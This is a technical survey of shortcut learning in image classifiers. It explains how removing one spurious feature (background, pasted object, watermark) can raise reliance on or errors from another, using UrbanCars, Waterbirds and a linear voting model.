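Hospitals could differ in how a device correlates with a disease, as well as in how common the disease is. For example, one hospital might fit the device to patients with the disease, while another fits it mainly to patients recovering from something else. The device would then be associated with the disease in the first hospital and with its absence in the second. A constructed dataset illustrates this with 2,000 examples, half in subgroup 0 and half in subgroup 1. Every example has a label and an attribute, each either 0 or 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of examples in subgroup 0 and 10% in subgroup 1.

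| Label | Attribute | Subgroup 0 | Subgroup 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 50 | 500 |

In the combined data, attribute and label agree in 1,000 of 2,000 cases. The attribute is independent of the label, so it would not count as spurious under the definition $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$. The subgroup is independent of the label as well. Together, however, they are highly informative. Let $s$ be the subgroup and $a$ the attribute, and consider the rule

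$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } s = 0 \\ 1 - a & \text{if } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

The rule is right in the four cells with 450 examples each and wrong in the four with 50 each, so it classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 examples correctly, or 90%. A model can follow it without using any core feature.

The usual checks do not reveal this problem. In each of the four groups formed by label and attribute, the rule is right for 450 of 500 examples, so its worst-group accuracy is also 90%. Over the eight cells formed by label, attribute and subgroup, the worst accuracy is zero. If the association disappears in use, so that all eight cells become equally common, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%. Yet each of the four label-attribute groups still makes up a quarter of the data, so someone who tracked only those four would see no group shift. The mix of subgroups inside each group has changed, although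 the definition of group shift assumes that it is fixed. Whether a change counts as group shift therefore depends on how finely the data is divided.

The reversal is essential to the 90%. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the rates of agreement in two equally large subgroups, with average $\bar{q}$. A classifier that knows only the attribute can be right with probability $\max(\bar{q}, 1-\bar{q})$. One that also knows the subgroup can reach

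$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(q_0, 1-q_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(q_1, 1-q_1)$$

If an attribute matches the label for 90% of examples in one subgroup and 10% in another of equal size, a classifier that uses only the attribute can reach 50% accuracy, while one that also uses the subgroup can reach 90%. With rates of 95% and 80%, both classifiers can reach 87.5%. When the attribute predicts the same label in both subgroups, knowing the subgroup changes how confident the classifier should be but doesn't change its best guess.

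A model can exploit a reversal only if it can infer the subgroup from the input. It cannot exploit the reversal in the easy many-to-many version of Spawrious, where one training environment shows bulldogs on dirt and dachshunds in the jungle, and the other swaps the backgrounds. The same image generator produced both environments, so nothing in an image indicates which environment it came from. None of the datasets described above has been shown to contain a reversal that a network exploits by inferring the subgroup, but medical data from several hospitals meet the main condition for one, since a few pixels of an X-ray are enough to identify the hospital.

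Balancing all eight cells formed by label, attribute and subgroup removes the rule's advantage. One can multiply the weight of each example by 5 in the small cells and by 0.56 in the large cells, or discard examples until every cell has 50. The attribute then agrees with the label half the time in each subgroup, so the rule is right only half the time. Balancing just the four label-attribute groups or the four label-subgroup groups would change nothing here, because each of these groups already has 500 examples. Balancing all eight cells requires subgroup labels for the training examples, and discarding would leave 400 of the original 2,000.

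## What happens when training removes one shortcut among several?

A method that stops a classifier from using one shortcut can leave it more dependent on another. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on UrbanCars, their dataset of cars pasted onto backgrounds beside a second object. They called it the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Whether this happens depends on which shortcuts a method acts on, and some methods avoided it in later experiments.

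### Ordinary training on UrbanCars

Worst-group accuracy cannot show which shortcut a network relies on, because the worst group is usually one where background and object both conflict with the car. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. They start from in-distribution accuracy, which is the average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training set. The background gap is the difference between that figure and the accuracy on images where only the background conflicts. The object gap and the joint gap are the corresponding differences when only the object conflicts and when both do. They trained a ResNet-50 six times in the ordinary way and averaged the results:

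| Test images | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups weighted as in training | 97.6% | |
| Only the background conflicts | 82.3% | −15.3 |
| Only the object conflicts | 86.4% | −11.2 |
| Both conflict | 28.4% | −69.2 |

The joint loss is much larger than 26.5 points, the sum of the two single losses, so testing one attribute at a time would badly underestimate it. When only one attribute conflicts, the other still supports the right answer. If the two carry about equal weight, they cancel out and the prediction depends on the car. When both conflict, the car has to outweigh the two together. On this reading, the car alone would give the right answer in about 84% of images, but it outweighs both attributes in only 28%. Training does little to improve this, since both attributes conflict in only 20 of the 8,000 training images.

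Alavi rebuilt the dataset and found much the same pattern, with an in-distribution accuracy of 98.5% and gaps of 8.3, 10.1 and 61.4 points. Because the rebuilt images keep car, object and background as separate layers, Alavi could also swap one layer without changing the others. Swapping the background changed 22.9% of the network's predictions, and swapping the object changed 18.0%. Neither swap changes the type of car, so the changed predictions are direct evidence that both attributes are shortcuts.

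### Labels for one shortcut only

A team that knows about one shortcut can label it in the training data and still miss another. Li and colleagues simulated this by testing four methods with labels for only the background or only the object. They used these labels both for training and for choosing the best epoch (one pass through the training data).

Group DRO trained on the four groups formed by combining car type with the labelled attribute. Subsampling discarded images until those four groups were the same size. Domain-independent training fitted a separate classifier on shared features for each value of the labelled attribute. Last-layer retraining kept the features from ordinary training and fitted a new final layer on a balanced subsample.

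| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary training | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
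| Object | Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

(Ordinary training used the labels only to choose the epoch, which made almost no difference.)

In all eight comparisons, the gap for the labelled attribute narrowed and the gap for the other attribute widened. Group DRO with background labels, for example, cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points but more than doubled the object gap, from 11.3 to 26.9. The same methods narrowed all three gaps when they were given labels for both attributes, so the missing labels caused the widening.

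The joint gap also shrank in all eight comparisons. With background labels, group DRO raised accuracy from 29.3% to 39.5% on images where both attributes conflict, but accuracy fell from 86.5% to 69.1% on images where only the object conflicts. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would therefore show the improvement but omit the loss.

The largest shift came from subsampling with object labels, which widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. This method balances the four groups by keeping 200 images from each, or 800 of the original 8,000. Within each type of car, the object then agrees with the label in half the images, while the background still agrees in about 95%. After this training, the object hardly affected the network's predictions, and the background decided most of them. The network was right on 32.9% of images where only the background conflicts with the label and on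 30.7% where the object conflicts too.

Part of that result may come from the loss of data, since 800 images give a network less chance to learn what distinguishes the cars. But data loss cannot explain all of it, because Group DRO keeps every image and still doubled the background gap, to 31.4 points, when it used object labels.

### Why an early model reveals only one shortcut

Several methods avoid the need for attribute labels by using the mistakes a network makes early in training. They assume that networks learn shortcuts before core features, so the images an early network gets wrong should be those where the shortcut conflicts with the label. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a new network with those images repeated many times. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) also starts from a briefly trained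 network. It splits the training images into two sets so that the relation between the network's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible from one set to the other. Li and colleagues then applied group DRO to the two sets.

With two shortcuts, the result depends on when the early training stops. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary network's predictions with each of the three parts of the image, using validation images where all combinations are equally common. If the network ignored a part, its predictions would match that part half the time.

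| Part of the image | Predictions that match it after epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 82.6% | 71.2% |
| Object | 60.6% | about 71% |
| Car | 55.2% | 63.4% |

After one epoch, the network mostly classified backgrounds and had learned little about cars. By the end of the second, its reliance had shifted from the background towards the object. The network may have learned the background first because it fills most of the image, while the object fits in a square covering a sixteenth of it. Consistent with this, *GRIT* (2025) found that replacing the background of an UrbanCars image changes its CLIP representation more than replacing the object does.

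The extra epoch changed which shortcut each method reduced:

| Method | Epochs of early training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

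The results after one epoch fit the learning order well. The early network makes most of its mistakes on images with an unusual background, so both methods correct for the background but not the object. After two epochs, both methods narrowed the object gap but made the background gap worse than under ordinary training. This is harder to explain, because by then the predictions matched background and object about equally often, which suggests that the mistakes should help with both. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the growing influence of the object, but the match rates alone don't explain why the background gap should worsen.

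When JTT's early training was extended to 40 to 60 epochs, its gaps were close to those of ordinary training, probably because a network trained that long makes few mistakes on its training images. Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one, narrowed the background gap to 11.6 points but widened the object gap to 18.4. Adding a second biased network, in the hope that each would learn a different shortcut, left all three gaps slightly wider than under ordinary training.

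*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem with cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass in daylight, and most of the camels stand in a desert at night. A network first learns to tell grass from desert. After the images it has already learned are removed, it learns to tell day from night, and it learns the animals only after those images are removed too. A single early network can therefore miss shortcuts that appear only after the dominant one is gone. For this reason, the paper's method, also called Sebra, removes images in stages.

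### Methods that alter the images

Editing the training images so that a shortcut stops predicting the label can also shift reliance to other shortcuts, and in one case it harmed the worst groups. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. On UrbanCars, it narrowed the object gap to 4.8 points but widened the background gap to 45.0 and the joint gap to 86.5. Accuracy on images where both attributes conflict with the label fell from 28% with ordinary training to about 10%.

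Some of the smaller effects that Li and colleagues count as Whac-A-Mole are less convincing. One method greys out the car in some training images and replaces its surroundings with noise in others. It eliminated the object gap and reduced the joint gap to 19.4 points, while the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0. The test set has 500 images and each gap is measured on about 125 of them, so a change of 0.7 points corresponds to less than one image. More likely, this method removed one shortcut and left the other as it was. The changes of 15 points or more with partial labels are far too large to dismiss this way.

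On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images edited to counter one shortcut at a time. They then measured the model's reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds. The watermark columns use ImageNet-W, which is the ImageNet validation set with a watermark added to every image.

| Edit to the training images | Accuracy lost with watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons | Accuracy lost with altered texture | Accuracy lost with a mismatched background |
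|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks added | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures altered | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds replaced | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Each edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted. But altering textures or replacing backgrounds also increased the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, plausibly because both edits preserve the watermark. The texture edit repaints a photograph in the style of a painting, which keeps the watermark's outline and sometimes makes it stand out more. Replacing the background doesn't remove the watermark, because the watermark lies across the object.

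However, the evidence is much weaker than on UrbanCars. Six points on cartons is only three images, and the overall loss from watermarks changed by half a point or less. The two measures of watermark reliance can also give opposite results. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch on altered textures gained more accuracy on watermarked cartons than an ordinary ResNet-50 but lost less over all classes.

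Some of the pretrained models that Li and colleagues tested rely less on watermarks and more on backgrounds than models trained only on ImageNet. This is also weak evidence of a trade-off, because the models differ in their training data and methods, so the lower reliance on watermarks may not have caused the higher reliance on backgrounds.

### Replications and exceptions

UrbanCars is a composited dataset with only two shortcuts of equal strength, and Li and colleagues ran all their UrbanCars tests on a ResNet-50. Later work has varied some of these conditions. In the rebuilt UrbanCars, Alavi tested several methods that need no attribute labels on the training images, again with a ResNet-50:

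| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| JTT | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2% |
| Sebra | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| EIIL | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1% |
| SPARE | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |

JTT shows the trade-off again, and so does Sebra, although Sebra was designed to handle several shortcuts. The apparent worsening in Sebra's object gap could be chance, since each method was run three times and the gap's standard deviation was 8.0 points. EIIL left the object gap unchanged here but more than doubled it in the original experiments, so the same method can evidently behave differently under another training schedule.

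SPARE and ShortcutProbe are counterexamples, since both narrowed all three gaps. SPARE clusters the training images in each class by the network's outputs early in training, then samples small clusters more often. ShortcutProbe uses held-out images with class labels to find directions in a network's features that represent shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to depend on them less. ShortcutProbe reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy, which shows that a method can reduce reliance on both shortcuts in this dataset without labels for either.

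The trade-off seen in UrbanCars also appears in a version of Waterbirds to which Alavi added a watermark. The background agrees with the label in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%. Randomising the backgrounds in training images lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicts with the label. Randomising the watermarks instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicts. These losses are consistent across five runs but small compared with the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds and to 85.8% with randomised watermarks. Randomising both raised it to 98.2%. A vision transformer from CLIP showed changes in the same directions, so the effect does not depend on the ResNet architecture.

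A fall in accuracy after mitigation is not always a Whac-A-Mole effect. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, trained linear classifiers on CLIP features of UrbanCars images without changing CLIP itself. They tested PRISM, a method that asks a language model which attributes might be spurious and removes the matching directions from the features. It made the classifier much worse:

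| Features | Overall accuracy | Worst group, background conflicts | Worst group, object conflicts | Worst group, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP features | 81.2% | 68.6% | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, attributes from a language model | 61.5% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, both true attributes named | 67.9% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 17.7% |

Part of the problem was that nothing would lead the language model to identify the pasted object as a shortcut. But PRISM did worse than no mitigation even when Mertia and colleagues named both attributes. They call this Whac-A-Mole and suggest that the directions for background and object overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. If the classifier had shifted from one shortcut to the other, accuracy should have risen in at least one of the two single-conflict columns, but it fell in both. Their other suggestion,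 that the method also removes information about the cars, fits these results better.

Zhao and colleagues applied JTT and EIIL to a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet-9, with different watermarks added to each class. They found no trade-off between the background and watermark shortcuts, but the experiment could hardly have revealed one, since neither method reduced reliance on either shortcut much. Ordinary training reached 98.0% accuracy on familiar images, 77.1% with random backgrounds, 73.6% with random watermarks and 74.2% with both. Unlike on UrbanCars, changing both attributes lowered accuracy no more than changing the watermark alone. JTT and EIIL changed each of the last three figures by at most 0.6 points. MiMu, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, hides part of the transformer's attention during training so that the model cannot depend on one region of the image. It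 raised the same three figures by 3.1, 6.8 and 4.5 points.

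## Why can removing one shortcut strengthen the effect of another?

On UrbanCars, methods that made a classifier rely less on the background often made it less accurate on images where only the object conflicted with the label. Alavi explains this with a linear model that scores labels using a weighted sum of features. Removing a shortcut removes its contribution on images where it helps as well as on images where it misleads. Suppose an image has a misleading background, and the classifier gets it right only because the object supports the correct label. Without the object's contribution, the background leads the classifier to the wrong label, even though the background's weight hasn't changed.

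### How features vote

The model has two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input has a core feature and several shortcuts, and every feature points to one of the two labels. Feature $f$ points to the correct label with probability $r_f$. The core feature can also point to the wrong label, for example when a blurred waterbird looks like a landbird. Given the label, the features are independent, so an image with a misleading background is no more likely than any other to have a misleading object.

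Because the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the odds of +1 equal to the probability of the features under +1 divided by their probability under −1. Independence turns this ratio into a product with one factor for each feature:

$$\frac{P(y=+1 \mid x)}{P(y=-1 \mid x)} = \prod_f \frac{P(x_f \mid y=+1)}{P(x_f \mid y=-1)}$$

A feature that points to +1 contributes a factor of $r_f/(1-r_f)$, and one that points to −1 contributes the inverse. Taking logarithms gives a sum:

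$$\log\frac{P(y=+1 \mid x)}{P(y=-1 \mid x)} = \sum_f v_f\, s_f, \qquad s_f = \log\frac{r_f}{1-r_f}$$

Here $v_f$ is +1 or −1, depending on which label the feature points to, and $s_f$ is the weight of its vote. A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that agrees half the time has a weight of zero.

Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, also predicts the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, so it can match this formula exactly. Its average loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities are the true ones, so with unlimited training data it learns these votes.

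A shortcut is covered if the mitigation method acts on it. Alavi models this as an edit to every training image that replaces only the covered shortcut with a random one, for example by pasting in a random background. The covered shortcut then agrees with the label half the time, so its vote falls to zero. The other votes keep their weights because the features are independent given the label.

In a group where the core feature points to the correct label, the margin in favour of that label is

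$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{j \text{ uncovered} \\ \text{and aligned}}} s_j \; - \sum_{\substack{j \text{ uncovered} \\ \text{and conflicting}}} s_j$$

The classifier is right about the group if $M$ is positive and wrong otherwise.

### A worked example

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of training images, the background in 95% and an object in 80%. Their votes are log 9 = 2.20, log 19 = 2.94 and log 4 = 1.39. These are the margins for each group under each choice of coverage, rounded after adding:

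| What conflicts with the label | Nothing covered | Object covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +6.53 | +5.14 | +3.58 | +2.20 |
| Background only | +0.64 | −0.75 | +3.58 | +2.20 |
| Object only | +3.76 | +5.14 | +0.81 | +2.20 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 | +0.81 | +2.20 |

When only the background conflicts and nothing is covered, the odds of the correct label are 9 × 4/19, or 1.9 to 1, which gives the margin of +0.64. Covering the object removes the factor of 4, so the odds fall to 9/19 and the margin to −0.75, and the classifier gets this group wrong. The background's vote is 2.94 in both cases.

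Covering the object also raises the worst margin from −2.13 to −0.75, because the object no longer adds to the error in the group where both shortcuts conflict with the label. The classifier still gets that group wrong, so worst-group accuracy is zero before and after and doesn't reflect this improvement or the new failure.

Covering the background instead lets the model classify every group correctly. The object is still a shortcut, but its contribution of 1.39 is too small to outweigh the core feature's 2.20.

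This robustness comes with lower accuracy on data like the training set, where the core feature is wrong 10% of the time. With nothing covered, the classifier follows the majority of the three features and is right on 96.7% of images. With the object covered, it always follows the background and is right on 95%. With the background covered, it always follows the core feature and is right on 90%, because the shortcuts no longer correct any of the core feature's mistakes.

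Khani and Liang (2021) had already found a similar problem in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* showed that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy and harm some groups more than others. The voting rule adds an exact condition for when removing a feature harms a group in classification.

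### How much coverage is enough?

The lowest margin belongs to the groups where every uncovered shortcut conflicts with the label:

$$M_{\min} = s_{\text{core}} - \sum_{j \text{ uncovered}} s_j$$

Covering one more shortcut removes a term from the sum subtracted in the lowest margin, so that margin rises and worst-group accuracy never falls. Accuracy can still fall in an individual group, because covering shortcut $j$ lowers the margin by $s_j$ in every group where that shortcut agreed with the label. The prediction for such a group changes from right to wrong exactly when its margin was positive but no larger than $s_j$. In the worked example, the margin was 0.64 and $s_j$ for the object was 1.39, so covering the object made the prediction wrong.

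All groups are classified correctly once the core feature's vote exceeds the combined votes of the uncovered shortcuts. The smallest sufficient set can therefore be found by adding shortcuts in descending order of their votes until the remaining votes total less than the core feature's. Zheng and Makar, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* (2022), also argued that handling a sufficient set of shortcuts is enough. Their method takes training data with many extra labels, some of which mark possible shortcuts, and identifies the relevant ones before training a robust model. They showed in theory and in experiments that the method finds a sufficient set, and that using this set gives more efficient predictors when data are limited.

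Removing the strongest shortcut first can still harm some groups along the way. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Covering the strongest shortcut lowers the margin from +2.74 to −0.20 in the group where only the second shortcut conflicts with the label, so the classifier now gets that group wrong. Covering the second shortcut as well makes the predictions correct for every group.

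The guarantee for the worst group assumes that covering a shortcut leaves the core feature intact. Real methods don't always leave it intact. On UrbanCars, CutMix reduced performance on the worst groups, perhaps because pasting rectangles over an image also hides parts of the car.

The results also assume that the method edits every training image. In simulations with 100,000 training examples, all of them edited, the fitted classifier disagreed with the voting rule in 0.39% of cases, all near-ties, and 98% of the predicted losses occurred. When Alavi edited only half the examples, 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the shortcut still predicted the label in the unedited half and so kept part of its vote. In the worked example, editing half the images would leave the object agreeing with the label 65% of the time overall, with a vote of 0.62.

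### When the training data contain no exceptions

The formula for the votes doesn't work if a feature always agrees with the label, because $r/(1-r)$ is then infinite. Alavi treats this case separately. This case matters because large networks can often fit their training data perfectly.

If a linear classifier can separate the training examples without error, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, since larger weights always lower the loss. But the ratios between the weights converge to those of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

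Suppose that the core feature and all uncovered shortcuts always match the label in training, and that feature $f$ takes the value $+m_f$ or $-m_f$. For a weight vector of fixed length, the training examples are farthest from the decision boundary when each of these features has a weight proportional to $m_f$. A feature contributes its weight times its value, so the size of its contribution is proportional to $m_f^2$. Covered shortcuts get no weight, because their values are random and relying on them would bring some training examples closer to the boundary.

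The same voting rule then applies, with $s_f = m_f^2$. A shortcut can now outweigh a core feature that is never wrong, simply because the shortcut's numerical values are larger. For example, a core feature of size 1 and shortcuts of sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have votes of 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. If the second and third shortcuts conflict with the label, the margin is 1 + 0.81 − 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.68. Covering the first shortcut lowers the margin to −0.13, and the model misclassifies the group.

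In this case the other shortcuts seem to gain weight. When the weights are scaled to a total length of one, the second shortcut's weight rises from 0.47 to 0.55. But the core feature's weight rises by the same factor, from 0.58 to 0.69, so their ratio stays the same. The model fails on the group because the first shortcut no longer adds to the score for the correct class.

### A test with four shortcuts

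Neural networks are not linear, so Alavi tested the rule on the cat and dog pictures whose patch, tint, border and grating each agree with the label 95% of the time. These four shortcuts were drawn onto the photographs by computer, so Alavi could randomise any of them exactly and show every test image with every combination of shortcuts. For each of the 16 possible sets of shortcuts to randomise, Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch five times.

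The animals are hard to recognise in these small images. A network that could use only the animal was right about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a vote of 0.99. Each shortcut has a vote of 2.94. The theory therefore predicts that covering fewer than all four shortcuts is not enough. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.7% and 6.3% with zero, one, two and three shortcuts covered, and 70.9% with all four.

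There are 32 ways to cover one more shortcut and 16 combinations of conflicting shortcuts, which makes 512 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. About half were increases in groups where the newly covered shortcut had been misleading, which almost any theory would predict. The more informative comparisons are the 148 in which the newly covered shortcut had been helpful and another, still uncovered, was misleading. In these, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points and rose significantly in only one.

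The shortcuts' effects on the network's output were also roughly additive, as the theory requires. Alavi measured how much a conflict in each shortcut alone changed the output for each image, then added these changes to predict accuracy when several shortcuts conflicted. The predictions were off by one percentage point on average.

In groups where every shortcut that conflicts with the label was already covered, covering a helpful one lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average. This contradicts the prediction of no change, which rests on the core feature being enough to keep the margin positive. Most of the loss came from the 32 comparisons that left no shortcut uncovered, where accuracy fell by 24.5 points on average. In the other 76 comparisons, the average fall was 1.8 points.

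The prediction assumed that the core feature always indicates the correct label, but this network often mistook cats for dogs. A helpful shortcut could correct such a mistake until the method covered that shortcut. The same thing happens in the worked example. When neither shortcut conflicts, the classifier is right even if the core feature is wrong, but with both shortcuts covered it is right only 90% of the time. A version of the rule that used each image's own margin predicted the size of the changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85. The failed prediction is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption of a reliable core feature than against the idea of voting.

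Alavi then added four more shortcuts and covered only the original four. Average accuracy in the 15 groups where only new shortcuts conflicted fell from 89.7% to 47.3%, so covering the original four did not teach the network to rely on the animal instead of the new shortcuts.

Giving each shortcut an equal vote and ignoring the animal produces almost the same figure. With four shortcuts left, the network should be right in the four groups with one conflict, right half the time in the six groups with two, and wrong in the five groups with three or four. The average accuracy across the 15 groups is 7/15, or 46.7%. Before coverage, the original four shortcuts supplied four correct votes in each of these groups.

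### Does the remaining shortcut gain weight?

A group's errors become more common if it loses a helpful vote or if a misleading shortcut gains weight, so a fall in accuracy is not enough to tell which happened. The shortcut's influence has to be measured directly. Alavi did this by switching a shortcut from agreeing to conflicting and recording the change in the log-odds that the network assigned to the labels. In the linear model, this change is twice the shortcut's vote.

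In the four-shortcut test, the average influence of an uncovered shortcut was 5.50 under ordinary training and 5.27 when others were covered. Both values are close to the theoretical 5.89 and show no general increase. But when each was the only uncovered shortcut, the patch had less influence than under ordinary training (6.0 against 7.5), while the grating had more (6.1 against 3.6). In one run, the network hardly used the grating under ordinary training and began to rely on it only when training covered the other three shortcuts. This increase resembles the stages in which Sebra's example network learns about cows and camels.

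A second test uses Waterbirds images with an added watermark. The table shows accuracy before and after training covers one of the two shortcuts, measured on images where only the other shortcut conflicts with the label.

| Network | Remaining shortcut | Influence before | Influence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Watermark | 2.6 | 3.3 | 97.3% | 93.5% |
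| ResNet-50 | Background | 4.4 | 5.0 | 91.9% | 86.2% |
| CLIP, whole network trained | Watermark | 2.6 | 4.0 | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, whole network trained | Background | 2.6 | 4.1 | 96.2% | 90.1% |
| CLIP, only a new last layer trained | Watermark | 5.6 | 4.9 | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| CLIP, only a new last layer trained | Background | 5.5 | 5.6 | 94.5% | 84.2% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for lost votes. Accuracy fell by 6.7 and 10.3 points, more than in the other networks, even though the influence of the remaining shortcut fell in one case and hardly changed in the other. The Whac-A-Mole effect can therefore occur without an increase in the remaining shortcut's weight.

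In the other four rows, influence did rise, but this is hard to interpret because the overall scale of a network's outputs varies between training runs, and a more confident network responds more strongly to everything. For one ResNet-50 run, Alavi reports how strongly the output responded to every edit. After training covered the background, the response to changing the watermark rose by 9%, while the response to replacing the bird rose by 33%, so the watermark's influence increased in absolute terms but fell relative to the bird's.

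The bird photographs support the direction of the predicted changes but not their size. There are four ways to cover one more shortcut, and each affects four groups, giving 16 cases. In 12 of them, accuracy changed by at least one point, consistently across runs and always in the predicted direction. However, the bird's average vote in the ordinary ResNet-50 was about 4.7, more than the two shortcuts' combined 3.5. If every image were average, the network would be right in every group, so the losses must come from images where the bird is harder to recognise.

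These measurements show that removing one shortcut can strengthen the effect of another because the removed shortcut no longer votes, even if the other's weight doesn't grow. Weights can also grow, at least for shortcuts that a network had neglected, but the evidence is too limited to tell how much this adds in general.

### Correlated shortcuts and penalties on weights

Real increases should be more common when shortcuts are correlated with each other beyond their shared link to the label, a correlation that the linear model rules out. Suppose that background and object always match in training, and that both agree with the label 95% of the time. Together they shift the log-odds by only 2.94, the same as either alone, because the second adds no information. A small penalty on squared weights would split this shift evenly, 1.47 for each.

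If only the background conflicts with the core feature at test time, the background and object contributions cancel, and the core feature determines the prediction with a margin of +2.20. Covering the object during training shifts its weight to the background, which then has the full 2.94, and the margin falls to −0.75. Half of this drop comes from losing the object's contribution and half from the background's greater weight. UrbanCars does not test this situation because its backgrounds and objects are independent given the car, but natural photographs probably contain many pairs of shortcuts that are correlated within a class.

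Penalties on weights can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed linear models in which a shortcut is correlated with an unlabelled causal feature. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, favours solutions that use few features. If the two features are perfectly correlated, it may keep the shortcut and drop the causal feature. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, reduces the weight on shortcuts but can shrink the weight on causal features too. Either penalty can therefore weaken the causal feature that is supposed to outweigh the remaining shortcuts.

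### Model size

In the linear model, giving conflicting examples more weight in the loss should reduce a shortcut's vote. If each group has the same total weight, the background agrees with the label in half of the weighted data, so its vote should be zero. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this reweighting works much better for small models than for overparameterised ones, which are larger than they need to be to fit every training example.

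When networks of increasing width were trained on CelebA with equal total weight for each group, the narrowest had an error of 25.6% on the worst test group, while those wide enough to fit the training set perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, logistic regression on random combinations of a fixed network's features had a worst-group error of 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit every training example. Average error fell on both datasets as the models grew.

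Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large model can use the background to classify the many aligned examples and memorise the few conflicting ones. A small model that uses the background gets those heavily weighted conflicting examples wrong, so it has to learn a better rule. They also argue that training favours solutions that need less memorisation, and that using the core feature could require more memorisation if that feature is noisy.

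Simulations supported this. With 90% aligned examples and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. Large models did no worse than small ones when the spurious feature contained no information, or when aligned and conflicting examples were equally common.

The maximum-margin case suggests why weighting can fail. The maximum-margin classifier depends on which examples the training set contains, not on their frequency or weight. Giving a conflicting example 50 times the weight therefore doesn't change the final ratios between the votes, so a shortcut that a method was meant to cover may keep its influence. Edited images can change the classifier because they add new combinations of core feature and shortcut to the training set. Sagawa and colleagues studied only one spurious attribute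 at a time. With several attributes, the smallest groups shrink further, which should make them even easier to memorise.

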